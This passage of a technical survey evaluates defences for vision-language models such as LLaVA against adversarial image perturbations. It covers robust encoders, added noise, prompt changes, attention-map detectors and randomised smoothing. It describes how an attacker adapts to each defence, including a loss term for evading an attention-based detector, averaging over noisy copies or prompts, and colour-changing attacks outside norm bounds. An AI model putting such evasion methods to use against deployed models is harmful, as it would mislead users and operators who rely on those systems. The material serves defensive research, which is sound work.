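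The same training failed when LLaVA kept its ordinary CLIP encoder. The average caption score on unaltered photographs from two datasets fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack stayed near zero. The basic version of this training changes only the language model and the connecting layer, so the attacker can still move the image features almost anywhere. The language model may then learn to rely less on the image, which would explain the poor captions of unaltered photographs. In the robust model, updating the encoder as well lowered the average caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

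Another drawback is that the MSCOCO caption score was lower when natural changes to a picture were more severe. The table shows how much it fell between the mildest and the most severe of five levels of each change.

| Change to the picture | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Snow | 13.6% | 50.2% | 22.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 31.2% |
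| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

Malik and colleagues emphasise that AdvXLCLIP-L does better than FARE, but ordinary CLIP performs much better than either in fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training may cause this weakness. Suppose fog leaves a bench only 6 steps brighter than the grass behind it. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 4 steps could remove the difference by darkening the bench by 3 and brightening the grass by 3. The training therefore makes the encoder less likely to use such faint differences, even when they are the only sign of the bench.

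Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one loses most of the robustness, because the attacker can exploit the weaker encoder. LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and CLIP scored 125.9 on unaltered MSCOCO photographs but 10.9 under the ordinary attack at 8/255. With AdvXL-G alone, it scored 75.6 under the same attack.

A robust encoder helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP at 8/255 lowered the score of LLaVA with the robust encoder FARE only from 117.9 to 114.1. But perturbations computed on FARE lowered the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9, so publishing a robust encoder could help attackers build perturbations that transfer to ordinary models.

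### Adding noise or changing the prompt

Adding random noise to a picture before captioning it is a defence that needs no retraining. Malik and colleagues found that, with LLaVA's ordinary encoder, noise raised caption scores under attack from almost zero to the level of robust models. The noise had little effect on the captions of clean pictures.

Increasing the noise raised the cosine similarity between the attacked picture's features and those of the clean picture from 0.53 to 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction), which suggests why noise weakens the attack. Random noise disrupts the precise pattern of pixel changes that an attack depends on, but preserves the main shapes in a photograph. For the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little room for improvement.

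An attacker who expects noise can optimise the perturbation to work on average over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues tested this attack, and the defence still helped considerably, but they state that the improvement does not extend to an attacker with full access who adapts completely to the defence. They also measured general caption quality under untargeted attacks and didn't check whether the defence removes a forced "dog" from an otherwise accurate caption. Such a caption could score fairly well with the wrong noun still in it.

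Changing the prompt did much less. *Robust-LLaVA* compared the usual request for a short caption with versions that first warned of an attack or added irrelevant text. These are the MSCOCO caption scores under attack:

| Text before the request | CLIP, 4/255 | CLIP, 8/255 | AdvXL-G, 4/255 | AdvXL-G, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | 76.8 | 46.6 |
| The image could be adversarially perturbed | 5.0 | 3.1 | 78.9 | 54.5 |
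| The image is adversarially perturbed | 4.8 | 3.1 | 81.9 | 53.6 |
| A random string of characters | 3.5 | 2.6 | 84.1 | 51.8 |
| A sentence about clouds over an ancient city | 5.3 | 3.1 | 87.7 | 58.2 |

The sentence about clouds worked at least as well as either warning in every column, so the benefit probably comes from using a prompt the attacker didn't expect rather than from the model acting on the warning. If so, an attacker could remove much of it by optimising the perturbation over several prompts at once.

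### Can an attention map reveal an attack?

A detector could flag pictures that produce unusual attention weights, without changing the model. PIP, a detector published in 2024, uses the attention weights that a vision-language model produces for an irrelevant question, such as whether the picture contains a clock.

Such a detector is useful only if it rarely flags clean pictures. Suppose it catches 98% of attacked pictures and flags 5% of clean ones, and one picture in a thousand is attacked. Among 100,000 pictures, it flags 98 of the 100 attacked ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the pictures it flags were attacked.

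A normal map does not prove that a picture is clean, because an attack can force a word by changing the content of a region without changing its attention weight. An attacker who knows the detector can aim for this directly. They have the original photograph, so they can compute its attention weights $a_i^{0}$ and minimise

$$\text{loss}(I+\delta) + \mu \sum_i \big(a_i(I+\delta) - a_i^{0}\big)^2 .$$

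The first term forces the target word, and the second penalises changes to the attention map. Raising $\mu$ keeps the map closer to the original, but may require more distortion or make the attack fail. *Attention Hijacking* used a similar penalty to shift attention towards the image instead.

Choosing the question at random makes this harder, because the attacker doesn't know which weights the detector will examine. But they can average the second term over many questions, much as they can over noisy copies. A detection rate measured only on attacks that ignore attention therefore doesn't show how well the detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

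### Guarantees from random noise

All the defences above have been tested only against particular attacks, and a better attack might defeat them. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

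$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.8, the guaranteed radius is 0.42.

Captions complicate the vote because "a woman plays tennis" and "a lady is playing tennis" would count as different answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to group answers with the same meaning before counting them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes end-to-end certification of word-by-word generation as difficult. Seferis and colleagues count only finished answers, so they don't need to analyse the decoder.

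Their theory also covers mistakes by the language model that groups the answers. They argue that an error rate below one half never makes the guarantee too generous, but their proof assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. With captions, the model might miss a changed word more often than it reports a difference that isn't there. Suppose 45% of the noisy copies produce "a woman is playing tennis" and 55% produce "a dog is playing tennis". If the model wrongly treats 30% of the "dog" captions as equivalent to the "woman" caption, "woman" receives 61.5% of the votes and a guarantee it should not have. For a one-word attack, searching each caption for "dog" would avoid this problem.

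Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.6 with harmful requests, classifying the answers only as harmful or harmless. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 roughly halved the average radius. On four graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

The guaranteed radius is small for defending against these attacks. At 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.2 with 1,000 and 1.6 with 10,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a unanimous vote among 1,000 copies would just cover the average Show-and-Fool perturbation for a complete sentence, which had a norm of 1.11. But changing every value of a 336 × 336 colour image by 8/255 gives a norm of 18.3, more than ten times the largest of these radii.

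Captions would probably get less protection than refusals, because a model can refuse a harmful request based on its text alone, whereas a caption depends on image details that strong noise hides. Noise with $\sigma$ = 0.1 would hide fewer details, but 10,000 unanimous votes would then certify a radius of only 0.32.

### Why these bounds miss changes of colour and texture

Adversarial training and smoothing protect against changes within a specified distance of the original pixels, but a natural-looking change can be much larger. The recolouring attack that turned "woman" into "dog" had a mean L-infinity distortion of at least 0.425 in the classifier tests, compared with 0.031 for a limit of 8/255. The inner step of adversarial training never produces such pictures, so the encoder doesn't learn to handle them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* reports that its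 colour and texture attacks also work on an adversarially trained classifier.

Simply raising the limit to 0.425 would not work. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could then compress every pixel of any photograph into the range from 0.425 to 0.575, leaving little more than a faint grey image. They could also use the remaining contrast to draw a different scene. An encoder trained to give the same features for all these pictures would have to discard most of what it needs to write a caption.

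A better inner step might search directly over plausible colours, for example by adjusting the hints to a colourisation network. The outer step would then need a more selective goal than keeping all the features the same. If an attack turns a blue umbrella red, the caption should still mention an umbrella, and "red" is now the correct colour. FARE's loss would penalise the correct change in the features as well as the false ones.
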